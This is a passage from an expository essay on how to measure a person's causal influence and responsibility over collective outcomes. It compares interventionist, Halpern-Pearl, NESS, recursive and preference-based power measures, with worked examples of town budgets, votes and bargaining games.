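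A post-policy intervention is still useful for predicting what will happen this year if the resident changes his mind and keeps quiet. The difference between the two results also shows how much of his influence depends on the mayor's knowledge. If she would learn of such a change seven times out of ten, the expected budget is 5.7 million and his influence averages 0.7.

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to interventions that only some of the players can see. Suppose the mayor and a treasurer each estimate what the median resident wants, and the town spends the smaller amount. If the median rises from 5 million to 6 million and only one of them learns of it, the other's estimate is still 5 million, and so is the budget. The budget rises to 6 million only if both know.

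A researcher who tells the mayor about the change creates a problem under Woodward's second condition. Suppose he persuades the resident to want 6 million and then telephones the mayor. The call affects the budget by a route that bypasses the resident's preference. The mayor would have spent 6 million after the call even if he had left the resident alone, so the result shows only that the budget follows what she believes. The experiment measures the resident's influence only if the mayor learns of the change through its ordinary consequences, such as what the resident tells his neighbours or how he answers a survey. Hammond and colleagues' models assume that the players know the probabilities and payoffs in the game. Someone applying them to a real town has to ask whether the mayor would learn of a change, and how.

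A known change in preferences may also have more than one possible result. In Ingham and Lovett's game, two people who can stop a third only by acting together may both act or both stay out, depending on what each expects of the other. Either outcome remains possible even if they come to care far more about stopping her. Hammond and colleagues allow for this by answering a causal question with a set of results, one for each equilibrium. We can then check whether something happens in every equilibrium, or report the highest and lowest figures. A measure of influence could therefore be a range instead of a single number.

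### Interventions that nobody could carry out

If no available way of changing a resident's preference meets Woodward's second, third and fourth conditions, the problem is similar to one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses for the claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides. Anything massive enough to move the moon might also pull on the oceans directly, so a clean intervention may be physically impossible. But we can use Newton's theory to calculate how the tides would respond if only the moon's pull changed, and Woodward argues that this is enough to support the causal claim.

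The philosopher Nancy Cartwright complained that interventionists refuse to call something a cause when their favourite test cannot be carried out. Interventionists answer that a causal claim depends on what would happen under an intervention, whether or not anyone performs one. Woodward adds that people can learn about causes by observation alone. Someone who concludes from observation that smoking causes lung cancer is committed to a claim about what an experiment would show.

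In the town's vote, the median rule plays the same role as Newton's theory. Assuming everybody votes sincerely, it implies that the budget would be 6 million if the resident at 5 wanted 6, and we do not need to know how he could come to want it. We can be less confident about the mayor, because the answer depends on how well she follows public opinion and on whether she would go on trying to match it. A hypothetical intervention shows only what follows from our assumptions about her. We need evidence from surveys, drafts or past changes of opinion to know whether those assumptions are right.

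Some imagined changes are too vague to have a definite result. Several statisticians, including Paul Holland and Donald Rubin, have held that a causal claim is defective if it is unclear what changing the cause would involve, and they gave race and gender as examples. The same worry arises when a description could refer to several changes with different effects.

Whether governments would raise taxes on profits if business owners came to favour it may depend on why the owners changed their minds. If they had concluded that better schools would give them better workers, they would go on investing as before. If they had stopped caring about profits, they might invest less, and a government worried about jobs might hesitate to raise taxes. On the interventionist reading, "if the owners favoured higher taxes, taxes would rise" is true only if taxes would rise under every intervention that made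 the owners favour them. A narrower claim about owners who have changed their minds about schools is easier to defend, because we have a better idea of what else they would do.

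## Outcomes with more causes than they need: shared influence and degrees of responsibility, 2004 to 2021

Even a clean change in one person's preference may leave the outcome as it was. Suppose the five residents decide by majority vote whether to build a bridge, and all five vote yes. If any one of them had opposed the bridge, it would still have passed by four votes to one, so each resident has an influence of 0, and the five influences add up to 0. But if any three residents had opposed the bridge, the town would not have built it, so as a group they have complete influence.

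Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined because it has more than one sufficient cause. If we change one resident's preference at a time, we cannot tell this town from one where an official chose the bridge before anybody voted. One remedy is to give each person a degree of responsibility for the result, even if she could not have changed it alone. Another is to change several people's preferences at once.

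### Testing a vote after altering others

In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed that we may alter other variables before testing whether something is a cause. To test one resident's yes vote, we change two of the other votes to no, which makes the count three to two, so her vote decides the result. By this test, her vote was a cause of the bridge, although the town would have built it without her vote.

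This permission could count too many things as causes, so Halpern and Pearl added a condition, which they illustrate with two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle a moment before Billy's would have. If Suzy had not thrown, the breaking would have depended on Billy's throw, which seems to make his throw a cause. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and the condition requires that the effect still occur when we restore such facts about the route from the supposed cause to its effect. If Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock still does not hit, the bottle stays whole, so Billy's throw was not a cause.

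Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this test into a number. If a person's vote was a cause of the result, then

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make her vote decisive. If her vote was not a cause, the degree is 0. When a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote matters, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. When he wins by 6 to 5, k is 0 and each of the six has a degree of 1. In the vote on the bridge, k is 2 and each resident has a degree of 1/3.

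These figures measure how secure the result was. They are not shares of a whole, since they add up to 5/3 in the vote on the bridge and to 6 in the 6–5 election. Chockler and Halpern suggest using them to check the fault tolerance of a computer system, because if a component has a degree of 1/3, the system can survive any two failures. Likewise, the result of the bridge vote would have been the same if any two voters had changed their minds.

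A resident may have to vote without knowing how the others will. Chockler and Halpern define her degree of blame as the degree of responsibility she should expect, given what she believes beforehand. Suppose she votes yes and regards the other four votes as fair coin tosses. The result is 3–2 in her favour in 6 cases out of 16, 4–1 in 4 cases and 5–0 in 1. Her degree of blame for the bridge is

(6/16 × 1) + (4/16 × 1/2) + (1/16 × 1/3) ≈ 0.52

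The first term, 0.375, is her chance of casting the deciding vote. The rest comes from cases in which the bridge would have passed without her.

A person's degree of responsibility can differ greatly from their degree of blame. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle holds a live bullet, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0. If none of them knows who has the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

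### Counting the sets that would have been enough

Lawyers had already met the same problem in cases where several people's acts produced one injury. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, an act is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to some set of things that really happened, and that set was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without the act.

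Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, illustrate this with three walkers who lift a fallen tree off an injured jogger. Any two of them could have lifted it, so no single walker's help was necessary, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody rescued the jogger. Under Wright's test, all three rescued the jogger, because each belongs to two pairs that could have lifted the tree, and neither pair could have done so without that walker.

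Braham and van Hees accept that an act either is or is not a cause, but they hold that it can be a cause more or less often. For each person, they count the sufficient sets in which that person's act is necessary, then divide by the sum of everybody's counts. In the vote on the bridge, the relevant sets are the ten possible groups of three residents. Each resident belongs to six of them, so each has a share of 6 ÷ 30, or 1/5. When everybody votes for the winning side, this share equals the rescaled Penrose-Banzhaf index, so an index designed for future votes can also measure each person's share in causing the outcome of a past one.

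Their measure can rank contributors differently from Chockler and Halpern's. In an example from Braham and van Hees, a committee of five adopts a proposal if voter 1 supports it or if at least three of the other four do. All five support it. Voter 1's vote is necessary in every sufficient set that contains voter 1 and at most two others, and there are 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 such sets. Each of the others is necessary only in the three sufficient sets of three that include that voter but not voter 1. The total is 11 + (4 × 3) = 23, so voter 1 has a share of 11/23 and each of the others has 3/23.

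Chockler and Halpern's formula gives all five voters a degree of responsibility of 1/3, because k is 2 for each of them. Voter 1 becomes decisive once two of the others switch, and any other voter becomes decisive once voter 1 and one more switch.

The figures differ because Braham and van Hees count the ways of bringing the decision about, which voter 1 could do alone. Chockler and Halpern instead count the voters who would have to change to undo it, namely voter 1 and two of the others. The first figure is useful for dividing the credit, and the second for judging how secure the decision was.

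Many lawyers and philosophers use a stricter version of Wright's test, in which every member of the set must be necessary. Braham and van Hees reject it as a basis for counting because it would give voter 1, who could carry the proposal alone, a share of 1/13 and each of the others 3/13. The stricter version leaves out every set that contains voter 1 and anyone else, because the other members are unnecessary.

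*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers 2020) combines the two approaches. It shows that a definition Beckers had proposed earlier amounts to Wright's test plus a condition that the cause make a difference.

### Reducing a landslide one vote at a time

Abizadeh's partial credit for winning votes, which gives each member of a 5–0 majority 3/5, comes from a different calculation. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021), which he wrote with Adrian Vetta, defines a voter's score in one division of votes from her scores in slightly closer divisions. A voter on the losing side scores 0, and a voter who could change the result alone scores 1. Any other voter scores the average of what she would score if one randomly chosen supporter of the winning side, possibly the voter herself, switched without changing the result.

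We can work this out for the bridge by starting with the closest vote. In a 3–2 vote, each winner scores 1. In a 4–1 vote, each of the four winners is equally likely to switch. A given winner scores 0 if she switches and 1 if someone else does, so her average is 3/4. In a 5–0 vote, she has a 4/5 chance of staying on the winning side, in which case her average is 3/4, so she scores 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/5.

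A voter's score can therefore be read as the probability that the voter would be decisive if winners dropped out at random until one more defection would change the result. Abizadeh and Vetta (2024) offer this "random walk" as one interpretation of the measure in its journal version.

| Vote and voter | Effect of changing that vote alone | Chockler and Halpern | Braham and van Hees | Abizadeh and Vetta |
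|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0, simple majority | 0 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| 11–0, simple majority | 0 | 1/6 | 1/11 | 6/11 |
| 6–5, a voter on the winning side | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 5–0, voter 1 could carry the proposal alone | 0 | 1/3 | 11/23 | 3/5 |
| 5–0, any other voter under the same rule | 0 | 1/3 | 3/23 | 3/10 |

Abizadeh and Vetta are mainly interested in voting rules, so they average the score over all possible divisions. In a committee of five that decides by majority, the scores add up to 3 however the members vote, so each member averages 3/5, compared with a Penrose-Banzhaf value of 3/8. If the committee requires unanimity, each member averages 0.225, compared with a Penrose-Banzhaf value of 1/16. The gap is proportionally much larger under unanimity because a proposal usually fails by several votes, and under the Penrose-Banzhaf measure an opponent gets credit for stopping it only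 if no one else opposed it.

Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, use such cases against the older measures. They propose five conditions on how a measure should treat voters with a veto, including a minimum for those voters' power. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure fails four, the Shapley-Shubik index fails two, and their own measure meets all five. This counts in its favour, but they also chose the conditions. Someone who wants to know how often a vote changes the result can keep the lower figure and accept that a single veto seldom does so under unanimity.

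### Whether being a cause is a reason to vote

In 1972, Goldman defined power by what would happen if a person wanted something else. His *Why Citizens Should Vote* (1999) applied the idea of overdetermination to elections. On the standard economic account, voting is worthwhile if the benefit of a better result, multiplied by the chance that one vote decides it, exceeds the trouble of going to the polls. In a large election that chance is so small that voting rarely seems worthwhile.

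Goldman replied that a vote can help to cause a victory without deciding it. He relied on the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes, which closely resembles Wright's test. Every vote for the winner belongs to some group of votes that would have been just enough to win, so every such vote is a partial cause of the victory, even in a landslide. Goldman concluded that citizens earn moral credit for helping to elect a good candidate. If people value this credit, he added, it can count as a benefit in the economic calculation, and voting may then be rational quite often.

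The political theorist Richard Tuck developed a similar argument in 2008, but counted only the votes that settled the election. Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Voting and Causal Responsibility*, explain the difference with a candidate who wins by 6,000 votes to 3,999. She needed only 4,000, so if officials count the ballots in some order, each supporter has a two in three chance of being among the 4,000 who settled the result. For Goldman, all 6,000 are causes, since he thought electoral conventions treat votes as simultaneous. In the US House of Representatives, for example, a roll call continues after the result is clear, because no vote officially counts until everybody has voted.

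The numbers depend heavily on the choice of test. Brennan and Sayre-McCord put the chance of deciding a US presidential election at no more than about 1 in 12,500. Tuck calculates that if the winner gets 62 million votes and the loser 58 million, the chance that a given supporter of the winner was among those who settled the result is about 0.94.

Brennan and Sayre-McCord doubt that the larger number should guide anybody's choices. Suppose 60 percent of a town will vote for the better candidate, and one of her supporters could do the town some good elsewhere on election day. He should go, since she will almost certainly win without him. In their other example, seven coast guards hear distress calls from a ship with 140 people aboard and a boat with one. The large rescue vessel needs a crew of six and the small one a crew of one. If all seven join the large vessel, each can claim a part in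 saving 140 people, but the person in the small boat drowns.

They also point out that someone who wants to help cause the result has a reason to vote for whoever is likely to win. Goldman's moral version avoids part of this problem, since helping to elect a bad candidate earns discredit, but it does not help with the coast guards. *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions*, a 2015 blog post, accepts that Goldman's voters contribute causally but questions whether such contributions matter morally.

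Goldman's view is more persuasive about people who have already voted. Brennan and Sayre-McCord consider a German who voted for Hitler in July 1932 and says in her defence that he would have done as well without her. They think this defence fails, but they explain her responsibility mainly by the support she gave him and partly by what her vote caused. In *Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?*, Nick (2021) observes that overdetermination has led recent writers to hold citizens responsible only collectively. Nick draws on Derek Parfit and Wright to argue that individuals can be responsible too.

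### Responsible for a result she could not change

When a result either happens or does not, anyone with influence over it also has responsibility for it on Chockler and Halpern's definition. If changing a person's vote alone would have changed the result, her degree of responsibility is 1. But a positive degree of responsibility does not show that she could have changed the result alone, since every voter in the 5–0 vote has a positive degree and none of them could have.

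In a non-voting example from Braham and van Hees, one firm dumps 2 litres of a toxin into a river and another dumps half a litre, when 1 litre is enough to kill all the fish. The smaller firm could neither have killed the fish by itself nor saved them by holding back. Braham and van Hees divide the toxin into five half-litre portions, any two of which would be lethal. Each portion is therefore an equal part of the cause, so the larger firm's share is 4/5 and the smaller firm's is 1/5.

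Peter Morriss held that a person is blameless for any harm she lacked the power to prevent, which would make the smaller firm blameless. Braham and van Hees think this is wrong because the firm is causally connected to the dead fish. They also distinguish a share of the cause from a degree of blame. Suppose a junior officer orders soldiers to kill a prisoner, and a senior officer, whom they would have obeyed instead, stays silent. The order and the silence have equal shares in causing the death, but the senior officer is more responsible because he had the authority to prevent it.

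A person may even deserve blame without having contributed to the result. In another of Braham and van Hees's committees, the voters have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The first three vote for a proposal that will foreseeably harm someone. The first two had enough votes together, and neither could have passed it with only the third, so the third voter's support did not contribute to the result. Braham and van Hees suggest that we could still blame the third voter, who avoided being a cause only by luck.

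Their measures concern what people have done, and they say that a measure of what people can do has yet to be worked out. A measure of influence has to cover what people can do. Chockler and Halpern's k comes closer to this than a share does, because it gives the number of allies a person would need. A resident who regrets the 5–0 vote and wants to reverse it at the next meeting must persuade two others. Whether she can do so depends on who the others are, which can't be determined from the vote or her degree of responsibility.

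### Changing a whole group's preferences

Instead of dividing up an overdetermined result after the event, we can ask how it would have differed if several people had wanted something else. Take the budget again, and suppose all five residents want 5 million. Write G for a group of residents and let each member's ideal point rise by the same amount d, while everybody else's stays put. Then

influence of G = [ x(p_G + d, p₋G) − x(p_G, p₋G) ] ÷ d

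where p_G stands for the ideal points of the group's members and p₋G for those of the other residents.

| Residents who want 1 million more | Town adopts the median | Town adopts the average | Expert always spends 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 1/5 | 0 |
| Two | 0 | 2/5 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 3/5 | 0 |
| All five | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row distinguishes the median rule from the expert, which the first row does not. It also shows that individual influences add up to the group's influence under the average but not under the median. Under the median, any division of the group's influence among its members needs a convention. For example, the Shapley-Shubik method considers every order in which the residents could change their minds and credits the third to change in each, which gives each resident 1/5. This figure is a share of credit, not the effect of changing one resident's mind,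 which is still 0.

The result also depends on which groups we consider. If we allow any group, everybody belongs to one with complete influence. Even a resident who has no vote does, because she and three voters form such a group. We can avoid this by counting only groups in which every member's change is necessary, which applies Wright's idea to changes of preference. In Ingham and Kolodny's referendum, where 2,000,001 white voters outvote 1,000,000 Black voters, the smallest groups that could have reversed the result consist of 500,001 white voters. No Black voter belongs to one, because they had all already voted against the measure.

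We might instead allow only changes that are likely to happen together. Suppose two of the residents live on one street, two live on another and one lives alone on a farm, and opinions change street by street. Then none of these three groups can change the budget by itself, although the town as a whole can. If three residents belong to a party whose members change their minds together, the party has complete influence.

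Degrees of responsibility depend on a similar choice. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes two voters who both support the winner, the larger of whom controls eight votes and could decide the election alone. If the larger voter may split the eight votes equally between the candidates, that one change makes the smaller voter decisive, so the smaller voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The degree would be the same even if the smaller voter had one vote against 1,000. If the larger voter must cast all the votes the same way, the smaller voter can never be decisive and has a degree of 0.

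No formula selects the right groups, because people measure influence for different reasons. To find out whether residents control their town at all, we should consider a change in everybody's preferences. If we want to know whether a persistent minority has any influence, we should consider a change in that minority's preferences alone. A campaigner needs to know what would happen if the people she could persuade changed their preferences.

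Large changes in preferences also have effects that small ones do not. A mayor who spends what she expects the median resident to want may never hear that one resident has changed his mind, but she will almost certainly notice if the whole town does. A group's influence may therefore exceed that of its members for a reason unrelated to the number of votes needed to win.

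## How large a preference change, in which direction and over what time, 2004 to 2026

The town manager who makes take-it-or-leave-it proposals wants to spend 9 million but proposes 8 million, because he needs the vote of the resident who wants 4 million. If he wanted 8.9 million or 20 million instead, he would still propose 8 million. If he wanted 7 million, he would propose that and it would pass. His influence is therefore 0 for a small change in his preference, 0 for any increase, and 0.5 for a fall of 2 million.

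To give a single figure for his influence, we have to decide which of these changes to consider. Economists have proposed a very small change, a switch to the preferences of each of the other people, or every possible change in his preferences.

### Small changes, averaged over many situations

Napel and Widgrén mostly use small changes in preferences. They ask whether a person could alter the outcome if she wanted to, and whether the outcome would then move as far as her preference did. They answer both questions with the derivative of the outcome with respect to her ideal point.

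Suppose three people choose a number between 0 and 1 by majority vote, and two of them want 0.3 and 0.6. The third has an influence of 1 if she wants something in between, because she is then the median voter, and 0 if she wants less than 0.3 or more than 0.6. If she wants exactly 0.3, her influence depends on the direction of the change, because the outcome rises if she wants slightly more but stays at 0.3 if she wants less.

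Napel and Widgrén then average the derivative over the preferences people might have. This is how they arrived at an influence of 0.625 for the proposer and 0.15 for each voter in their take-it-or-leave-it game. The proposer offers a number between 0 and 1, needs four votes out of five, and gets the status quo of 0 if the offer fails. All six ideal points are random and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Write s for the proposer's ideal point and m for the second-lowest of the voters' ideal points. The proposer can do without the lowest voter but not the second-lowest, who accepts anything up to 2m. So

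outcome = 2m if m is less than s/2, and s otherwise

In the first case, the second-lowest voter constrains the proposer and has an influence of 2, while the proposer has none. In the second case, the proposer gets what he wants, so his influence is 1 and the voters have none. The first case has a probability of 0.375, so the proposer's average influence is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. Each voter is equally likely to be the second-lowest, so each constrains the proposer with probability 0.075 and has an average influence of 2 × 0.075 = 0.15.

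Napel and Widgrén also treat the five voters as a single council whose ideal point is m. The council's average influence is 2 × 0.375 = 0.75, slightly more than the proposer's. The council determines the outcome less often than the proposer does, but when it does, the outcome moves twice as far for the same shift in ideal point.

Preferences can change in more directions when the outcome has several parts. If a town sets separate budgets for schools and roads, a resident may come to want more spending on schools, more on roads, or more on both. Napel and Widgrén suggest either picking the direction that matters for the question, such as a general swing towards more conservative positions, or taking the largest effect in any direction.

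Matthew Braham suggested another measure to them, based on the smallest change in a person's preferences that would affect the outcome. The smaller that change, the more power the person has. In the town's median vote, the resident who wants 4 million would have to want more than 5 million before the budget moved, while the resident who wants 9 million would have to want less than 5 million. The first resident therefore has more power by this measure, although both have an influence of 0 for small changes.

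### Borrowing the other players' preferences

Görlach and Motz argue that measuring influence by small changes in preferences can miss influence that a person clearly has. In their example, two players must agree on a number. Player 1 wants 1 and player 2 wants 2, and if they fail to agree, the number will be 2.5. Player 1 makes one offer. Player 2 will accept 1.5, which is as far from 2 as 2.5 is, but nothing lower, so player 1 offers 1.5. If player 1's ideal point moves slightly, the offer stays at 1.5, so the derivative of the outcome with respect to that ideal point is 0. But if player 1 wanted 2, the players would settle on 2.

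They therefore replace a player's preferences with those of each other player in turn. For player i, and for each other player j with different preferences, they calculate

[ uᵢ(actual outcome) − uᵢ(outcome if i had j's preferences) ] ÷ [ uᵢ(outcome if everyone had i's preferences) − uᵢ(outcome if everyone had j's preferences) ]

and then take the average over all j. Here uᵢ is the value that player i, with her actual preferences, places on an outcome. The numerator is the effect of the switch, measured by how much worse the new outcome would be for her as she is now. The denominator is the effect that the same switch would have if she were what Görlach and Motz call a local dictator, someone who always gets the result that would follow if everybody agreed with her.

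In the example, the outcome is 0.5 away from player 1's ideal point and would be 1 away from that point if she had player 2's preferences, so the numerator is 0.5. If she were a local dictator, the switch would move the outcome from 1 to 2, so the denominator is 1. Her influence is 0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.5 for player 2.

Görlach and Motz derive the formula from five axioms, which are conditions that they think any such measure should satisfy:

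1. Irrelevant extensions: a player's score stays the same if the researcher adds further hypothetical preferences to the list of relevant ones.
2. Null players: a player whose preferences never affect the outcome scores 0.
3. Local dictators: a local dictator scores 1.
4. Compound games: if a random draw that everyone sees decides which of several games the players play, a player's score is the average of her scores in those games, weighted by their probabilities. This applies when the players would get the same results by agreeing with one another in each game.
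5. Proportionality: if a small change in a player's preferences has the same effect in one game as a larger change has in another, her score is proportionally higher in the first.

Görlach and Motz prove that only their formula satisfies all five axioms, provided that the players' preferences conflict and that the players together have some control over the outcome. The first axiom has the largest effect on the choice of preferences. Under it, only preferences that some player actually holds can affect the score. Görlach and Motz defend this axiom by arguing that any list of hypothetical preferences is partly arbitrary.

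The formula can give negative scores. Suppose three countries must agree on a number, and they want 0, 0.5 and 1. The country at 0 makes an offer to the country at 0.5. If the offer fails, the country at 0.5 bargains with the country at 1, and they would settle halfway between their ideal points, at 0.75. The country at 0.5 is just as happy with 0.25 as with 0.75, so the country at 0 offers 0.25 and the country at 0.5 accepts. If the country at 1 had wanted 0.5 instead, the country at 0.5 could have held out for 0.5. Wanting 1 therefore moves the agreement from 0.5 to 0.25, further from 1, and Görlach and Motz give that country a score of −0.25. The other two countries score 0.5 each.

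In the cake game, player 1 expects nine tenths of the cake but has no influence, so she scores 0. Player 2 expects only a tenth but scores 1, because the score is a share of what the players control together, which is only the division of the cake in the one case out of ten where player 2 makes an offer. Görlach and Motz's measure is useful for comparing the players within a game, but a player who scores 1 may control little. The expert who spends 5 million whatever the residents want has no score, because the denominator is 0.

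Görlach and Motz also show how the measure might apply to a cartel. Suppose a firm that took on a rival's preferences would stop producing and earn no profit. Its influence is then its profit under the cartel agreement divided by the profit it would make as a monopolist. In one of their examples, three firms with different costs would make monopoly profits of 0.20, 0.16 and 0.12. If the agreement gave them 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, each would have an influence of 0.25, even though the most efficient firm would earn 42 percent of the cartel's profits. They suggest that a court could use such figures to divide the compensation that cartel members owe.

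### Every outcome a person could bring about

Basteck and Lojkine, whose paper appeared in 2025 and in a revised version in 2026, do not choose among the possible changes, because a person's menu contains every outcome that her preferences could bring about. The three approaches give different pictures of the town's median vote:

| Budget the resident wants (millions) | Influence for a small change | Görlach and Motz's score | Menu (millions) |
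|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.17 | 5 to 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.27 | 5 to 7 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.71 | 4 to 7 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.13 | 4 to 5 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.09 | 4 to 5 |

The residents at 2 and 4 have the same menu, because either could raise the budget to any figure up to 7 million by coming to want that much. The resident at 4 ranks higher on Görlach and Motz's measure because a smaller change in her preference would have the same effect.

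Basteck and Lojkine make two criticisms of Görlach and Motz's measure. One is that the other players' preferences are not always the right ones to borrow, and a person deciding alone has none to borrow. Robinson Crusoe, choosing between a book and an opera, would have no score, although the choice is entirely his. Borrowing also makes a person's score depend on who else is involved. If we add a manager who has no vote and wants to spend 20 million, the score of the resident at 5 falls from 0.71 to 0.59, although she can do the same things as before.

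Their other criticism is that Görlach and Motz measure the effect of a change by how much the person minds it, so the score depends on the strength of that person's preferences as well as their order. In the example with ideal points 1 and 2, suppose each player's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance from the ideal point, rather than the distance itself. Both players rank all the outcomes as before, and player 1 still offers 1.5. Her dissatisfaction is now 0.25 with the actual outcome and 1 with the alternative, so her score rises from 0.5 to 0.75 even though neither outcome has changed.

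Menus avoid both problems but can be hard to compare. If one menu contains everything in another and more, it gives the person more influence. Otherwise, Basteck and Lojkine count the outcomes in each, treating two outcomes as one if the person would be indifferent between them whatever her preferences. In a yes-or-no vote, the average size of a person's menu is 1 plus her chance of casting the deciding vote. Counting still ignores how different the outcomes are. A menu with budgets of 4 and 5 million is the same size as one with budgets of 4 and 20 million, although the second gives the resident much more influence.

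Menus can also show influence over what happens to other people. In one example of a trading system that Basteck and Lojkine describe, Ann, Bill and Carla each own a house. Bill and Carla both want Ann's house most and each other's second. If Ann wants to keep her house, Bill and Carla swap, so Carla gets Bill's. If Ann wants Bill's house, she swaps with him and Carla stays where she is. If Ann wants Carla's house, they swap and Carla gets Ann's. Carla can therefore end up in any of the three houses depending on what Ann wants, although Ann cares only about where she lives. This is surprising because everybody starts with a house and nobody has to trade.

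Basteck and Lojkine apply the method only to strategy-proof rules, under which people gain nothing by misstating their preferences. This excludes the manager's proposals and most other bargaining. They hope someone will extend the method to games in which people adjust their strategies to one another. Görlach and Motz's approach can already handle such games, but they doubt that researchers can usually work out what would happen under every possible preference.

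### Whether a person's preferences belong in the measure

Braham and Holler see power as an ability, and in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (2005) they rejected all measures based on preferences, including the one Napel and Widgrén had published the year before. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg's *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index* (2011) quotes their main claim, that if power is the ability to affect an outcome, a measure of someone's power must not refer to her preferences about affecting it. Braham and Holler argued that people can have abilities they do not use, that someone who does not want to do something may still be able to do it, and that wants and desires are not normally part of the idea of an ability.

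*The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, Napel and Widgrén's reply, gives an example of how others' responses to a person's preferences can change what he can do. What Muammar Gaddafi could buy with Libya's oil money depended on what other governments thought he would do with imported chemicals and engineering parts. The American response changed when his aims appeared to change.

Napel and Widgrén also deny that there is a sharp line between being unable and being unwilling to do something. Braham and Holler would remove the lift from the options of someone with claustrophobia, but not from those of someone who always takes the stairs for exercise. Since a strong dislike can shade into a phobia, it is hard to say when the lift should be removed. Napel and Widgrén would instead weight each possibility by how likely it is.

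They thought that some of the disagreement came from a misunderstanding. Braham and Holler had good reason to object to equating power with satisfaction, but a measure of sensitivity does not do this. Basteck and Lojkine add that we can hold other people's preferences fixed and vary only the person's own. In the town's vote, a resident's menu is the same whatever she actually wants, which meets much of Braham and Holler's objection. The derivative does not meet it, because it depends on what she wants. If the resident who wants 9 million came to want 4.5 million, her influence for a small change would rise from 0 to 1, although she would still have one vote out of five.

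Schmidtchen and Steunenberg use a vote on legislators' pay to show what an analysis of the rules alone leaves out. A, B and C vote in that order, and a pay rise needs two votes. Each wants the rise, but would most like it to pass while voting against it, to avoid annoying constituents. A votes against it, knowing that B and C will then both have to vote for it. The rise passes, and A gets the best result, although each has one vote.

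A does best in this game but has no influence over whether the rise passes, because it would still pass if A came to oppose it. If B came to oppose the rise and A knew, A and C would both vote for it and it would pass. If A did not know, A would still vote against it, as would B, and it would fail. B can therefore stop the rise only by keeping the change of mind secret, whereas the resident with the mayor has influence only if the mayor finds out.

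### Why an average distance does not remove luck

Schmidtchen and Steunenberg were also defending the 1999 index based on a player's average distance from the outcome. Steunenberg and colleagues knew that someone may be close to an outcome by luck, and hoped that averaging over many combinations of preferences would remove it. They compared each player's average distance with that of somebody who has no say:

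index = (distance for the person with no say − distance for the player) ÷ distance for the person with no say

A player who always gets exactly what he wants scores 1, and one who does no better than the person with no say scores 0.

Napel and Widgrén's *Strategic Power Revisited* (2002) tested the idea on three voters who choose between −1, 0 and 1 by majority, with 0 as the status quo. Voter 1 always wants 0. Voters 2 and 3 are each equally likely to want any of the three numbers, independently. The outcome differs from 0 only if voters 2 and 3 both want −1 or both want 1, which happens in two cases out of nine. Voter 1's average distance from the outcome is therefore 2/9, compared with 4/9 for each of the others, so voter 1 ranks as the most powerful on the index.

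The index would rank voter 1 highest even if voter 1 had no vote, so this ranking is not evidence of the influence that voters in the centre often have in majority votes. Suppose we take away voter 1's vote and require voters 2 and 3 to agree before they can change the status quo. The outcome is the same as before in all nine cases. The average distances and the ranking are therefore also the same, although nothing would change if voter 1 came to want something else. Averaging has not removed the luck, because voter 1 always wants the middle position, which is also the outcome when the other two disagree.

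Steunenberg and Schmidtchen later suggested comparing each player with a separate person who has no say. If this person always wanted 0, as voter 1 does, the two would be equally close to the outcome and voter 1 would score 0. That is right if voter 1 has no vote but wrong if voter 1 has one. For example, if voter 2 wants 0 and voter 3 wants 1, the outcome is 0, but it would be 1 if voter 1 wanted 1. We can see this influence only by imagining that voter 1 wants 1, which never happens.

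In their 2011 defence, Schmidtchen and Steunenberg argue that no single definition captures the essence of power, and that we should judge a definition by its usefulness for answering a question. They cite work by Annick Laruelle and colleagues, who think that success matters more than casting the deciding vote when choosing a rule for a committee that can only accept or reject proposals. This is a good reason to measure success, since people choosing a voting rule care how often members will get what they want. But success isn't a measure of influence, and someone who wanted to know whether voter 1 had any control would still get the wrong answer from the index.

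### How long the change lasts

We also have to decide how long a change in preferences lasts and how soon to look for its effect, because the three measures do not specify either. Suppose the town has signed contracts and hired staff, so it cannot change its spending quickly. Each year it closes a tenth of the gap between its budget and the one residents want. The budget is 5 million, which is what all five residents want. They then come to want 6 million.

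If the change lasts, the budget rises to 5.1 million after one year. In the second year it rises by a tenth of the remaining 0.9 million gap, to 5.19 million. After T years it has risen by (1 − 0.9ᵀ) million. If the residents go back to wanting 5 million after a year, the budget starts to fall, and the increase that remains T years after the first change is 0.1 × 0.9ᵀ⁻¹ million.

| Years since preferences changed | Influence if the change lasts | Influence if it lasts one year |
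|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The residents' influence after ten years is therefore 0.65 if they keep wanting the larger budget and 0.04 if they don't. A lasting change has the same effect as a series of one-year changes, so adding up the effects of the ten one-year changes gives 0.65.

The current budget therefore also reflects what residents wanted in the past. Last year's preferences have a weight of 0.1, and those from more than ten years ago have a combined weight of 0.35. If many people have moved away since then, former residents may have more influence on the budget than newcomers. The one-year figure measures how far the town responds to what a newcomer wants this year, however well it follows its residents in the long run.

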